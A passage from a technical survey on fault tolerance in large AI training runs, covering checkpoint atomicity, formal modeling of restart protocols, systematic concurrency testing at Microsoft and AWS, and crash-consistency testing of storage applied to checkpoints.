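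Draining does not fully solve the problem of late messages, because a failed component can't finish its work. The system still has to reject anything it sent before failing. The system could do this with attempt numbers, or by ensuring every old process and connection is gone before the next epoch starts.

The retry rule also has a liveness problem. If the model's numbers overflow on some piece of data, training on it again may fail the same way every time, leaving the run stuck. Google's engineers added a "training hold" that pauses a model when it hits a permanent error, to avoid wasting chips.

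### Are large checkpoints rarely atomic?

A checkpoint is atomic if either all of its shards reach storage or none do. Borrill (2026), in *Why Atomicity Matters to AI/ML Infrastructure*, argues that large checkpoints seldom are. Suppose a checkpoint has *K* shards and each one independently reaches storage with probability *q*. All of them arrive with probability *q*<sup>*K*</sup>, and none with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*K*</sup>. Every other outcome is a partial checkpoint:

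Pr = 1 − *q*<sup>*K*</sup> − (1 − *q*)<sup>*K*</sup>

With *q* = 0.9999 and *K* = 4,096, *q*<sup>*K*</sup> is about 0.66 and the last term is practically zero, so about 34% of checkpoints would be partial. Borrill's example is a 70-billion-parameter model split across 2,048 workers, with two optimizer shards per worker. He calls non-atomic checkpoints "the expected outcome" at this scale.

The algebra is correct, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. If each worker writes its weights and optimizer state as a single file, *K* is 2,048 and the figure falls to about 19%.

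The failures are also not independent. When a machine dies, all its shards fail together, and a storage outage can block every shard at once. If the 4,096 shards fail in groups of eight, only 512 independent failures are possible, and the probability of a partial checkpoint drops to about 5%. For a given *q*, correlated failures make partial checkpoints less likely, because they leave more checkpoints untouched. Borrill incorrectly writes that they make partial checkpoints more likely.

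Borrill's values of *q* are assumptions, but they can be roughly tested against figures in a second paper of his. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) cites Meta's training of Llama 3, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. At that rate, an interruption would hit about 0.5% of checkpoint saves if each took one minute, and about 15% if each took 30 minutes, as the paper says saving to remote storage can. With one shard per GPU and *q* = 0.9999, the formula gives 81%. The assumed *q* therefore looks too low for that run, although the comparison leaves out any failed writes that did not interrupt the job.

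Even if the 34% were right, a partial checkpoint in the repaired protocol would never get a manifest, so no restart would load it. The run would lose about one save in three and sometimes repeat more work after a failure, which would cost money but not corrupt the model. The formula gives the probability that a save fails. Borrill treats it as a reason to distrust checkpoints that look complete, but that follows only if the system cannot reliably tell complete checkpoints from partial ones.

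Borrill also proves that there is no clock time at which every shard is certain to have switched from the old checkpoint to the new one. The coordinator doesn't need such a time, because the checkpoint becomes valid in a single event, when the manifest appears. His own remedy is similar. Workers save provisionally and report to a coordinator, which commits the checkpoint only if all of them are ready. He acknowledges that this is two-phase commit, a standard database protocol. A TLA+ specification of it takes 112 lines, according to *TLAPS-Bench* (2026).

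Some checkpointing systems take steps to keep their saved shards consistent with one another, although Borrill says that existing systems just assume this consistency. Google's Controller writes no checkpoint after a failure, and *TierCheck* uses commit markers. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a system that marks a checkpoint as ready only after uploading all its files and its manifest, so that other machines never read a partial upload. However, the six-step counterexample shows that a manifest protects a run only if the coordinator counts the right acknowledgements.

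### How much harm a mixed checkpoint does

Borrill works through an example with AdamW, a common training algorithm that keeps a running average *m* of recent gradients (the calculated directions for changing the weights). Each step sets the new average to 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the latest gradient *g*. Suppose a restart at step 1,000 loads the correct weights but the average from step 999. The next average is then wrong by

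0.9 × (*m*<sub>1000</sub> − *m*<sub>999</sub>) = 0.09 × (*g* − *m*<sub>999</sub>).

Borrill leaves out the *m*<sub>999</sub> on the right and says that the error compounds, but each later step multiplies the error by 0.9, so about 0.5% of it remains after 50 steps. The weights keep the small shift that the error caused.

Training can survive much cruder repairs. *All is Not Lost* (2025) describes a recovery method that uses no checkpoints. When a machine holding some of a model's layers failed, the method replaced the lost layers with a weighted average of the neighbouring ones, and training still converged. *Elastic deep learning in multi-tenant GPU cluster* (2019) presents a system that returns to a checkpoint after a failure by default, but lets users continue with a slightly inconsistent model instead.

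One mixed checkpoint would therefore probably not ruin a run, though it could do more harm if the attempts had used different data or settings. Even a harmless mixture would leave the engineers with a false record of how they trained the model, which could mislead anyone trying to reproduce the run or explain an odd result.

### Few published models of training orchestration

There seems to be no published TLA+ or P model of checkpointing and restart in a large training run. There also seems to be none of elastic training, in which a job gains or loses machines while it runs, of the Kubernetes controllers that restart training jobs, or of Ray, a popular framework for distributed Python programs. Cheng and colleagues' 48 systems include databases, blockchains and a network operating system, but no training framework or job controller. Companies may have private models.

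The work most similar to this model is probably a set of TLA+ specifications for ArmoniK, a platform that splits large computations into tasks and runs them on a cluster. *A Compositional Strategy for Verifying Fault-Tolerant Dynamic Task Graph Scheduling* (Delamea, 2026) reports that rare sequences of failures had left tasks stuck in ways that were hard to reproduce. The specifications treat each retry of a task as a separate attempt. They limit the number of attempts and require that every failed task due for a retry eventually gets a new attempt. Delamea has proved some of these properties fully and others in part. The specifications do not yet cover failures in the message queue or the file storage, which would include a late acknowledgement.

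Others have modeled Kubernetes, which runs programs across a cluster. It relies on many controllers, each of which monitors the cluster and moves it toward a desired state, as Sun, Gu and colleagues explain in *Anvil* (2024). *KUBEDIRECT* deals with a problem much like the late acknowledgement, in which a scheduler with outdated information restarts a program after a machine has shut it down. *Kivi* (2023) presents a tool that uses the model checker SPIN to search for bad interactions between controllers, but the tool runs into state explosion on clusters with hundreds of machines. A training job depends on controllers like these, but the models in *KUBEDIRECT* and *Kivi* don't include checkpoints.

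Researchers have also modeled federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. *Correct orchestration of Federated Learning generic algorithms* (Prokić, Ghilezan and colleagues, 2023) checks that two simple algorithms never deadlock and always finish. *Translating Federated Learning Algorithms in Python into CSP Processes Using ChatGPT* (Popovic, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) automates the modeling step, and *Towards Formal Verification of Federated Learning Orchestration Protocols on Satellites* (2024) extends the approach to spacecraft. These algorithms do orchestrate training, but the problem differs greatly from restarting thousands of GPUs from a checkpoint.

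*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) comes closer to the restart problem, but for AI agents rather than training. Its TLA+ model covers what should happen when an agent's workflow stops and resumes, and has just 59 distinct states. Khan also tested five real frameworks. After he killed the process, one of them, LangGraph, repeated work that it had already recorded as done. When several processes resumed the same paused workflow at once, each could carry out an action that a person had approved only once. Restarting is harder for agents than for training runs because an agent may have done something it can't undo, such as sending a payment, while a training run can discard an hour of failed work.

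Developers of elastic training mostly rely on tests. *LiveR* (2026) describes moving a 1.7-billion-parameter model to a new arrangement of GPUs during training, then comparing every number with a reference copy and finding no differences. This is good evidence that the move itself is correct, but little evidence of what happens if a machine fails halfway through.

Two-phase commit is close to a textbook exercise in TLA+, so difficulty probably does not explain the gap. A more likely reason is that a failed training run wastes its owner's time and money, whereas a cloud provider whose database loses data has to answer to its customers.

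### What the model leaves out

In the small model, a shard is only a label for the attempt that wrote it. The manifest would still satisfy the invariant if a faulty GPU miscalculated or the weights overflowed. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) applies formal methods to the calculation itself, which is a separate problem from restarting. Borrill suggests a runtime check that takes little compute. After loading a checkpoint, the training job runs the model being trained on a fixed batch of data and compares the loss with the value recorded when the checkpoint was saved. This would catch large errors but miss subtle ones.

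The model has no clock either. It doesn't distinguish a worker that needs a second to save its shard from one that needs a week, and "eventually" sets no deadline. This makes the safety result stronger, since it holds however slow a machine is, but the model also can't detect one of the more expensive faults in a real cluster. Borrill describes how the link between a GPU and its host can fall back to less than a tenth of its normal speed without reporting an error. That one link could slow the whole run while the invariant and the liveness property still held.

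## Testing real code under controlled thread and message orderings

The repaired checkpoint protocol works only if the coordinator ignores acknowledgements from earlier attempts. A programmer could follow that rule in the main code but forget it in the retry code. TLC would not catch the mistake, because it does not check the code. Deligiannis, McCutchen and colleagues therefore consider checking a design necessary but not sufficient, and in *Uncovering Bugs in Distributed Storage Systems during Testing (not in Production!)* they also test the running code.

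### Taking control of the scheduler

In an ordinary test, the operating system decides which thread runs next, and network delays decide which message arrives first. Running the test a thousand times mostly repeats the common orderings. In systematic concurrency testing, a tool makes these decisions instead:

1. It lets one thread run at a time and pauses it wherever the order could matter, such as when it takes a lock or sends a message.
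2. It lists the threads that could run next, picks one, and records the choice.
3. It continues until the test ends or a check fails.
4. It starts the test again and makes different choices.

The record lets an engineer replay a failure as often as necessary with a debugger attached.

The tool also chooses when timeouts and crashes happen and which messages are lost. To make this possible, engineers replace the parts outside the code under test with mocks, which are stand-ins that the tool controls. A mock timer can go off at any moment. A mock storage service can save the data and still report an error, as real ones sometimes do. *Building Reliable Cloud Services Using P# (Experience Report)* (Deligiannis, Ganapathy and colleagues, 2020) describes using these mocks to test crash recovery. The test stops every part of a service at an arbitrary point, then restarts the service. The mock storage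 keeps its contents, so the real recovery code has to continue from whatever the service had saved.

To catch hangs, engineers write a monitor that is "hot" while the system has required progress still to make and "cold" once it has made it. No test can run forever, so the testing tool reports a hang if the monitor stays hot for too many steps. A scheduler that keeps choosing the same thread would starve the others and cause false alarms. Microsoft's tool Coyote avoids this by switching to purely random choices after a set number of steps, according to *Industrial-Strength Controlled Concurrency Testing for C# Programs with Coyote* (Deligiannis, Senthilnathan and colleagues, 2023).

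### Random priorities and their guarantee

Even a small program has too many possible orderings to try, and choosing a thread at random at each step rarely finds some simple bugs. Suppose two threads each add 50 entries to a list, and the program fails only if the first thread finishes before the second starts. Random choices would produce that ordering about once in 2<sup>50</sup> runs, or once in a quadrillion.

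*A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, by Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, describes a scheduler that makes far fewer random choices. It gives each thread a random priority at the start and always runs the highest-priority thread that can continue. At a few randomly chosen steps, it lowers the running thread's priority below all the starting priorities. It would find the list bug in about half of its runs, because whichever thread has the higher priority finishes first.

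They define the depth *d* of a bug as the smallest number of ordering constraints that are enough to trigger it. If one thread uses an object before another has created it, the depth is 1. If a thread checks that an object exists, another thread deletes it, and the first thread then uses it, the depth is 2, because the deletion must come after the check and before the use. For a test with at most *n* threads and *k* steps, the scheduler makes *d* − 1 priority changes and finds a bug of depth *d* in each run with a probability of at least

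1 / (*n* · *k*<sup>*d*−1</sup>).

Roughly, the thread that needs to be late has a 1/*n* chance of getting the lowest priority. Each further constraint requires a priority change at one particular step, which has a 1/*k* chance.

With 4 threads, 1,000 steps and a bug of depth 2, each run has at least a 1 in 4,000 chance of finding the bug. The chance of missing it in *r* independent runs is at most (1 − 1/4,000)<sup>*r*</sup>, which falls to 5% after about 12,000 runs. Reaching the same bound for a bug of depth 3 would take about 12 million runs.

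If this test could expose a bug of depth 2, twelve thousand runs had at least a 95% chance of exposing it. Twelve thousand clean runs do not make it 95% likely that the code has no bug of depth 2. The guarantee doesn't cover bugs that need a different input or that no check in the test would detect.

The scheduler often triggers a bug at a much higher rate than guaranteed, because many different orderings can trigger the same bug. For a bug in Dryad, a data-processing system, the guaranteed chance was 0.002% per run, but Burckhardt and colleagues measured 16%. A million runs under heavy load without the scheduler never triggered it.

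The guarantee also depends on what the tool treats as a thread. C# programs often split one line of work into many small tasks. If each task gets its own random priority, the scheduler ends up choosing at random at every step. Coyote's developers solved this by letting a task that continues earlier work inherit that work's priority. They compared three strategies on 111 tests of an Azure service with 54,000 lines of code. Twenty-one tests failed under at least one strategy: 17 under the new one, 13 under the original priority scheduler, and 9 under purely random scheduling. Since no strategy exposed all 21 failures, it makes sense to run several.

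### What Microsoft's engineers found

Microsoft's earlier tool, P#, extends C# so that programmers can write and test a real service in the style of P. The best-documented bug it found was in a new version of Azure Storage. A program called the Extent Manager counted the copies of each piece of data and ordered a repair when one was lost. Its stress test occasionally failed because a lost copy was never replaced, and for months the developers could not find out why.

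They connected the real Extent Manager to mock storage machines, using 684 lines of test code that took about two weeks of part-time work. P# reproduced the failure in about 11 seconds. A storage machine failed, and the Extent Manager lowered its count of copies from three to two. Then a status report the machine had sent before failing arrived, and the Extent Manager raised the count back to three, so it never ordered a repair. If this happened twice more, no copies would remain and the count would still be three. The mistake is much like the one in the checkpoint model, where the coordinator counted an acknowledgement from before a restart. After the developers fixed it, 100,000 further runs found no failures.

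P# did less well on a library for moving a database table while programs are using it. The standard test found seven of eight real bugs in 100,000 runs. It missed the eighth because the random inputs almost never included the input that triggers that bug. When the developers supplied it, P# found the bug in under a second.

The example closest to AI training is PoolManager, part of the job scheduler Azure Batch. PoolManager creates and resizes groups of virtual machines for parallel jobs. If it crashes after allocating three of ten machines, it has to restart and allocate the other seven without losing track of the first three. Microsoft's engineers rewrote it in P#, and the tests found hundreds of bugs, many of them before they reached the shared code. Ten thousand runs of the crash test took about two minutes on a laptop. In more than a year of operation, nobody reported a production bug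 in a feature that the P# tests covered.

Adding the same feature to both versions of PoolManager also took the engineers six person-months in the old version but only one in the new. But the rewrite had replaced an outdated design, so better testing can explain only part of the difference. Two of the report's authors helped create P#.

Eight other Azure services used P#. When a bug reached production, the cause was always a missing test or a mock that left out something the real service could do. The mocks therefore deserve at least as much attention as the scheduler. PoolManager's mock of Azure Storage alone was about 800 lines long.

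P# works best for services that engineers write in its style from the start. Coyote removes that requirement by automatically modifying compiled C# programs so that it can control them. Microsoft's teams ran it about 71,000 times a month and got around 10,000 failures, though many of these could be repeats of the same bug.

### Simulation at AWS

AWS has similar tools for Rust, a language it uses for much of its infrastructure. Shuttle tests concurrent Rust code under random thread orderings, and AWS Labs' *shuttle 0.9.1* cites Burckhardt and colleagues' scheduler among its techniques. AWS engineers have used it on ShardStore, the storage software inside S3. Loom, an older tool, tries every ordering, so its results are stronger but it can only handle much smaller tests. AWS Labs also publishes TraceForge, which explores every order in which messages could arrive in a given test. If TraceForge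 finishes without finding a violation, none exists under that test's assumptions.

AWS engineers can use Turmoil to simulate a whole distributed system deterministically. It lets the tester delay or break network connections between simulated hosts, by hand or at random from a fixed seed. Brooker and Desai explain that engineers often choose the orderings themselves, for example by recreating one that caused a past bug. They do not say how many bugs AWS has found with Shuttle or Turmoil, so AWS's published evidence is weaker than Microsoft's.

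A simulation is repeatable only if nothing in it depends on chance or on the real clock. *Deterministic simulation testing for async Rust* describes how engineers at S2, a data-streaming company, made their simulation repeatable with Turmoil and Tokio, a popular Rust framework. Tokio can run everything on one thread, fix the random numbers it uses for scheduling, and pause its clock so that time passes only when the program sleeps. A test of a 30-minute timeout, like those that end hung training jobs at ByteDance, could then finish almost immediately.

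### Checking logs against a specification

Trace validation requires the code to log what it does, but it does not require control of the scheduler. AWS's PObserve checks logs from tests or production against the P specification that engineers used for the design. Brooker and Desai give no results for it, but Microsoft has published a detailed account of similar work.

*Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe et al., 2024) applies trace validation to a Microsoft platform for running trustworthy applications on machines whose operators may be dishonest. The platform has 63,000 lines of C++ and is the basis of Azure's tamper-proof ledger. Its nodes agree on a single log of transactions using a modified version of Raft, a standard protocol. Because of the modifications, existing proofs of Raft no longer applied.

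Suppose the coordinator's log in the checkpoint protocol contains the line "counted A in attempt 2". The specification allows this only if A has already sent an acknowledgement in attempt 2. TLC goes through the log line by line, looking for a sequence of steps that the specification allows and that matches every line. If A has sent no acknowledgement in attempt 2, no sequence matches and the check fails.

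Real logs are incomplete. The Microsoft logs, for example, didn't record lost messages, so TLC had to allow for a message disappearing between any two lines, which made the number of possible histories enormous. Only one history has to match, so the team made TLC follow each one as far as it could before trying another. This reduced one check from about an hour to less than a second.

A failed check does not identify the culprit, which may be the code, the specification or the logging. The engineers usually started from the line where the longest matching history ended. Their work uncovered six serious bugs in the code:

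| Bug | How the team found it |
|---|---|
| While the group of nodes was changing, two leaders could win the same election | 48 hours of model checking on a 128-core machine |
| The code left out one of Raft's conditions for committing a transaction | Comparing the code with the specification |
| A rejection from another node could make the leader commit transactions wrongly | Trace validation, then simulation of the corrected specification |
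| An outdated message could make a node delete committed transactions | Trace validation of existing tests |
| A node could confirm transactions without checking that they matched the leader's | Trace validation, while investigating the bug above |
| A node leaving the group could stop responding too soon and halt the system | Simulation, after making the specification more accurate |

Trace validation was directly involved in finding three of the six bugs. It also exposed differences between the specification and the code, and correcting the specification allowed other methods to find more bugs. The engineers' fix for the missing Raft condition passed every test. Months later, trace validation led them to make the specification more precise, and a simulation then showed that the fix was itself unsafe. The bug involving outdated messages is the best argument for trace validation, because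 existing tests had already triggered it but passed, since their checks were too weak to detect it.

The platform was already in use, but the team fixed all six before they affected any customer. The team was lucky with the election bug, which could do harm only if operators changed several nodes at once. Operators had always changed one at a time.

Adding the logging took about a day, and getting most of the logs to match took two engineer-months. A second, simpler specification took one engineer-week. The checks now run automatically as the code changes. AI agents that write TLA+ models, such as those of Cheng and colleagues, have probably since reduced the engineering time this work takes.

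### Applying this to training software

The same methods should work for training orchestration, which is similar to PoolManager's job, although none of these systems trains AI models. To test checkpointing, engineers could run the real coordinator with mock workers and mock storage, and restart the job at arbitrary points. They would check that every manifest lists shards from a single attempt and use a monitor to confirm that the run eventually resumes. The late-acknowledgement bug has a depth of about 3 because the restart must come after A's first save, A's acknowledgement must arrive after the restart, and the coordinator must publish before A saves again. In a test with 5 threads and 50 steps, each run would be guaranteed at least a 1 in 12,500 chance of finding the bug. About 37,000 runs would give a 95% chance of finding it, and would take under eight minutes at PoolManager's speed.

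Cluster schedulers are also good candidates for this kind of testing, as are data loaders, which feed training examples to the workers. A data loader's processes pass batches through queues, and a test could check that a restart doesn't skip or repeat examples.

The main practical obstacle is programming language, since Coyote works on C# and Shuttle on Rust, but most training software combines Python with C++. In *Nekara*, Agarwal, Deligiannis and colleagues offer a library for building similar testers on other platforms. They tried it on open-source systems and cloud services, but someone would still have to connect it to each framework. Coyote can't control native code, such as compiled C++, so it treats each call to that code as a single step and waits for it to finish. Bugs inside that step stay hidden, and a replay may not reproduce a failure.

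Collective operations are hard to test this way because they run in native libraries and on GPUs. A mock could stand in for them by letting workers continue only once all have called the same operation. This would catch a worker that calls operations in the wrong order after a restart and leaves the others waiting forever. It would miss bugs in the communication library and hangs caused by faulty hardware. Wan and colleagues' count of hangs at ByteDance does not show how many a mock like this could have prevented.

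GPU kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, are harder still to test this way. Each kernel may run thousands of threads, and the GPU's hardware decides their order. A testing tool that controls only the main processor cannot pause these threads or replay their order. Tests of restart logic can avoid the problem by replacing the arithmetic with fixed results, but finding a race inside a kernel requires a different tool.

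Trace validation avoids the language problem, because Python and C++ can both write logs. However, events from thousands of machines are hard to put in order, because the machines' clocks never agree exactly. Attempt numbers and message identifiers would help, because they show which acknowledgement belongs to which save even when the timestamps are wrong.

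## Checking that stored data survives a crash, from S3 to checkpoints

The proof of the checkpoint protocol assumed that storage keeps every file it has accepted. Storage software can break that promise if it crashes partway through a write. Engineers at AWS have described in detail how they look for such bugs in ShardStore, the program that keeps data on the disks inside S3. (The name comes from S3's term for a piece of a customer's object, which is unrelated to the shards of a checkpoint.)

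S3 keeps copies of each object on several machines, so a crash bug on one of them does not lose a customer's data. Bornholt and colleagues still wanted to prevent these bugs because S3 has to rebuild any contents a machine loses in a crash by copying them over the network, and a machine that restarts in an unexpected state may need an engineer to repair it.

### How ShardStore orders its writes

ShardStore makes at least three writes to store one object: the data, an index entry giving the data's location, and a record of where the newest part of the index is. It also updates a pointer that marks how far it has filled each region of the disk. The object is safe only once all of these are on disk. If the machine crashed after the index entry reached the disk but before the data did, the index would point to data that did not exist.

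Many storage systems protect data from crashes by first writing their intended changes to a log. ShardStore controls the order of the writes instead. Each write comes with a dependency, which lists the earlier writes that must reach the disk before it, and returns a new dependency for later writes to use. The calling code can check at any time whether a dependency is persistent, meaning that everything it covers is on disk. This design avoids the extra writes that a log requires, but one missing dependency can lose data. Ordinary tests rarely expose such a bug because it loses data only if the machine crashes at the wrong moment.

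### Running the code against a simple model

The engineers wrote a reference model for each component. The real index is a complicated structure split between memory and disk, and its model is an ordinary hash table. As in the photo example, a test runs random operations on both and compares the results. The test runs the real index code and simulates only the disk. The operations include reclaiming disk space and rebooting, which do nothing in the model, so if either changes the contents of the real index, it has a bug.

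A purely random test would mostly read keys it had never written, because two random keys almost never match. The engineers therefore made reads favor existing keys. They also made data sizes favor values close to the size of a disk page, where bugs are common. Copying the object sizes and the mix of reads and writes from production traffic had no effect.

When a test fails, the tool shrinks the failing sequence by removing operations and reducing numbers while the test still fails. It cut one sequence from 61 operations, including nine crashes and 14 writes totaling 226 KiB, to six operations, including one crash and two writes totaling two bytes. Shrinking works only if the same sequence always gives the same result, so the engineers had to control every source of randomness, such as Rust's standard hash table, which lists its contents in a different order on each run.

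The tests also make individual disk operations fail. The model is too simple to predict exactly which data survives a disk error, so after an error the tests allow a read to return nothing, but never the wrong data.

### The crash property

Bornholt and colleagues define crash consistency with two properties:

1. Persistence: if ShardStore reported a write as persistent before a crash, the data is readable after the crash, unless a later persistent write replaced it.
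2. Forward progress: after a normal shutdown, every write is persistent.

The second property is needed for the same reason as the photo service's liveness property: it rules out a system that never reports success.

To test persistence, the engineers added an operation called *DirtyReboot*, which chooses which data in memory reaches the disk before it crashes the system. After the restart, the test tries to read every earlier write that ShardStore had reported as persistent. *DirtyReboot* makes one choice per component, so either all of the index's unsaved entries reach the disk or none do. The engineers also built a version that tries every combination of disk blocks. It was much slower and found no further bugs, so they leave it off by default.

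One of the bugs required an unusual coincidence to make ShardStore lose data it had reported as persistent. ShardStore starts each chunk of data with a fixed two-byte code and puts the same random identifier at both ends. In the failing test, the end of a chunk spilled onto a second disk page, and a crash lost only that page. After the restart, ShardStore wrote a new chunk at the start of the second page and reported it as persistent. Later it scanned the region to reclaim space. The scan should have rejected the damaged chunk because part of its second identifier was lost, but the lost bytes happened to match the two-byte code that had replaced them. The scan therefore accepted the damaged chunk and skipped the new one that overlapped it, and ShardStore lost the new chunk.

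If exactly two bytes spill over, the chance of that match is 1 in 65,536. Few people would think to write a test for it, but the random tests found it on a developer's own machine before anyone had reviewed the code.

These tests run one operation at a time. For concurrent code, the engineers used Loom on small pieces and Shuttle on larger ones. Loom found a case in which one task had written part of the index but not yet recorded that part's location, so another task deleted it as unused. The engineers don't test crashes during concurrent operations because they found no effective automated way to do it. This is a serious gap because production machines are nearly always running several operations at once when they crash.

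### What the checks found, missed and cost

The checks caught 16 issues before they reached production: five in ordinary behavior, five in crash recovery and six in concurrency. Most could have lost data or stored it incorrectly. Two of the 16 were mistakes in the reference models.

The models total 450 lines, about 1% of the 44,048-line implementation they describe. The code that runs the comparisons is much longer, with 4,860 lines for ordinary behavior, 2,661 for crashes and 901 for concurrency. AWS's *How automated reasoning helps Amazon S3 innovate at scale* reports that the models and comparison code added about 13% more code on top of the implementation. However, 13% is roughly their share of the whole code base, including ordinary tests, and they equal 20% of the implementation alone.

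Two experts in formal methods worked on the project full-time for nine months, and a third joined for three. They first wrote the models in specialist languages, then switched to Rust after talking with the ShardStore team about who would maintain them. The team's engineers, none of whom had used formal methods before, also use the models in unit tests as stand-ins for the real components, which gives them a reason to keep the models up to date. By 2021 these engineers were making almost all the updates to the models. They had last edited 18% of the lines in the models and tests, though the experts' code still made up most of the total.

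One bug got past the checks, and a person caught it in code review. An engineer had added a cache to a component, and every test configured the cache to be very large. The tests therefore almost never triggered a cache miss, and a later change broke the code that handles misses. Once the engineers made the cache smaller, the tests found the bug automatically. The team now measures which lines of code the tests reach.

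Amazon Science's *AWS team wins best-paper award for work on automated reasoning* claims that the method gives nearly all the benefits of a formal proof. The cache bug is a good reason to doubt this, because a proof would have had to cover the untested code. Bornholt and colleagues are more careful, saying that they knew of no bug that had passed the checks and reached production but could not rule one out.

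Researchers have fully verified some smaller storage systems. For the file system FSCQ, they proved what each standard file operation may leave behind after a crash. VeriBetrKV, a key-value store, needed seven lines of proof per line of code. At that rate, ShardStore would need more than 300,000 lines of proof, though AI models could now write much of it.

### A reference model for checkpoints

Checkpoints are much larger than most objects in S3. According to *TierCheck*, a common training setup needs 14 bytes per parameter: two for the weight used in calculations, and 12 for a more precise copy and the optimizer's two running averages. A trillion-parameter model therefore has checkpoints of about 14 terabytes.

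Most crash bugs depend on the order of events, so a tester could run the real checkpointing code with shards of a few bytes instead of writing terabytes. ShardStore's bugs often appeared when data was close to the size of a disk page, so some shards should be just above or below the size at which the software splits an upload into parts.

The reference model needs four operations. Here *v* identifies a checkpoint by its step and attempt, and *w* is a worker:

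```
Save(v, w, data):   shard'[v, w] = data

Publish(v):         every worker has a shard in v
                    published' = published with v added

Load:               returns all shards of the newest v in published

Delete(v):          published contains a version newer than v
                    published' = published with v removed
```

The first lines of *Publish* and *Delete* are conditions. The persistence property here requires that if the system reported *v* as published before a crash, *Load* returns *v* or a newer published checkpoint after the crash, with every shard holding exactly what its worker saved. Forward progress requires that, if nothing fails, the system publishes every checkpoint that all the workers have saved.

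The tester also needs a crash operation like *DirtyReboot*. For a training cluster, it should choose how much fails. If only a process dies, the machine's memory survives. If the machine dies, copies on other machines survive, and if a whole rack loses power, there may be nothing left but remote storage. The crash could come at any of these points:

| Crash point | What may be left | What *Load* must return |
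|---|---|---|
| A worker is copying its state out of GPU memory | Part of a shard | The previous checkpoint |
| Some workers have saved their shards | An incomplete checkpoint | The previous checkpoint |
| All workers have saved, but there is no manifest | All the shards | The previous checkpoint |
| The coordinator is writing the manifest | All the shards, perhaps with a manifest | Either checkpoint, but the same one for every worker |
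| The cleanup job is deleting the previous checkpoint | The new checkpoint and part of the old one | The new checkpoint |
| The workers are loading after an earlier crash | Everything that was there before | The same checkpoint as on the first try |

*PHOENIX* (2026) describes a simple defense against the first kind of crash. Each worker alternates between two memory buffers, so an interrupted copy damages only the buffer being written. For the fifth kind, the cleanup job should delete the manifest before the shards. If a crash happens between the two deletions, the leftover shards waste space, but no worker will try to load them when it restarts.

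Some designs need a different reference model. *LayerCheck* (2026) presents a system that saves some layers of a neural network more often than others and deliberately restores a mixture of old and new layers. This system would fail the test above even when working as designed, so its evaluation has to test whether training stays stable after such a restart instead.

### Deleting the last good checkpoint

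Suppose each worker saves space by deleting its old shard as soon as it has written a new one:

1. A and B save their shards at step 500, and the coordinator publishes the checkpoint.
2. At step 750, A saves its new shard and deletes its old one.
3. B's machine dies before B has saved.

The checkpoint at step 750 has no shard from B, and the one at step 500 no longer has a shard from A. The manifest for step 500 still exists, so the restarting job tries to load that checkpoint and fails. If there is no older checkpoint, the run has to start over.

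A random test with crashes should find this bug quickly, because any crash after A's deletion and before the coordinator publishes the new checkpoint triggers it. An ordinary save-and-load test would pass every time. The deletion violates the reference model, because no newer checkpoint exists until the coordinator publishes one.

This rule is harder to follow when a system stores checkpoints in several places. The system in *TierCheck* keeps copies in a machine's own memory, in a neighboring machine's memory and in remote storage. It saves a full checkpoint every 50 steps by default and small updates in between. A fast machine might finish its part of a new checkpoint and, while the new checkpoint was still uploading, delete the old one and the updates that followed it. If that machine then failed, the old checkpoint would still be in remote storage, but some of the updates needed to bring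 it up to date would be gone. The system therefore deletes nothing until every machine's part of the newer full checkpoint is in remote storage and a coordinator has announced it.

On 16 GPUs with 20-billion-parameter models, this system recovered in 9 to 10 seconds from a software failure, about 18 seconds from a machine failure, and 24 to 26 seconds from a simulated rack failure. Three older systems took 33 to 64 seconds. Saving at every step made training 11% to 15% slower in tests with 40-billion-parameter models.

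The paper states its deletion rule in words, without a formal specification or proof. Its experiments measure speed, storage use and the effect of restarts on training, but none deliberately crashes a machine during deletion, when the rule matters most. Recovery is also less exact than the paper sometimes suggests. The small updates keep only about 1% of the entries in each large gradient, so the rebuilt weights approximate the lost ones. In a test on a model with 124 million parameters, training with repeated failures ended with a slightly lower loss than training without them. This is reassuring about the model's quality, but the system would still fail a test that required recovering the exact weights.

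### Resuming an interrupted update

Loading a checkpoint discards recent work, even if only a process has died and the weights are still in GPU memory. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) presents a system in which a separate process owns that memory, so a replacement worker can take over the weights where they are. But a crash in the middle of an update leaves some weights new and others old.

Leto divides the weights and optimizer state into chunks and updates them one at a time:

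1. It copies the chunk's old values into an undo buffer.
2. It updates the chunk.
3. It recalculates the parity, which is redundant data for rebuilding damaged memory.
4. It marks the chunk as committed.

After a crash, Leto restores the interrupted chunk from the undo buffer and continues from there. The undo buffer added 0.6% to each training step's time, compared with 7.1% for copying the whole state before each update. Leto recovered in 6 to 19 seconds on clusters of up to 72 GPUs, 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best alternative on each model. It works only when the hardware is still usable, and after any other failure it needs an ordinary checkpoint. Kim and colleagues cite a study of 19 large jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures.

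Leto's goal is close to a formal property. Given the same data, random numbers and settings, and assuming deterministic execution, the model's state after each completed step must match that of a run without failures, no matter when the failures happen. Kim and colleagues tested this but did not prove it. Every 10 steps of a 100-step run, they killed a worker during an update and made some of its memory unreadable. The loss matched that of the undisturbed run. With the chunk mechanism turned off, the loss became incorrect after the first crash and soon became NaN (not a number).

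Roughly ten crashes are weak evidence that stored data survives a crash at any possible moment. By comparison, AWS engineers run tens of millions of random test sequences before each deployment of ShardStore. Leto's update procedure is short enough that a model checker could try a crash after every step of a small version. This would be a good first project for anyone who wants to use formal methods on training software.

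### Wrong values, stored correctly

All of these checks compare what the system loads with what it saved, so they can't detect silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip produces a wrong value without reporting an error. A GPU's error-correcting codes protect its memory but not its arithmetic circuits, and a checkpoint's checksum still matches because the software calculated it from the wrong value.

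Borrill's comparison of losses doesn't help here either, because the losses at saving and after loading both come from the same wrong weights.

Detecting a wrong calculation requires a second copy of it, which large training runs already have. They usually train several replicas of the model on different data, combine the replicas' gradients, and apply the same update to each, so the replicas' weights should be bit-for-bit identical. Poolside, which makes AI models for programming, periodically compares hashes of the weights across replicas, according to its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). It trained the larger of its two models on 6,144 GPUs and saved checkpoints mainly to S3.

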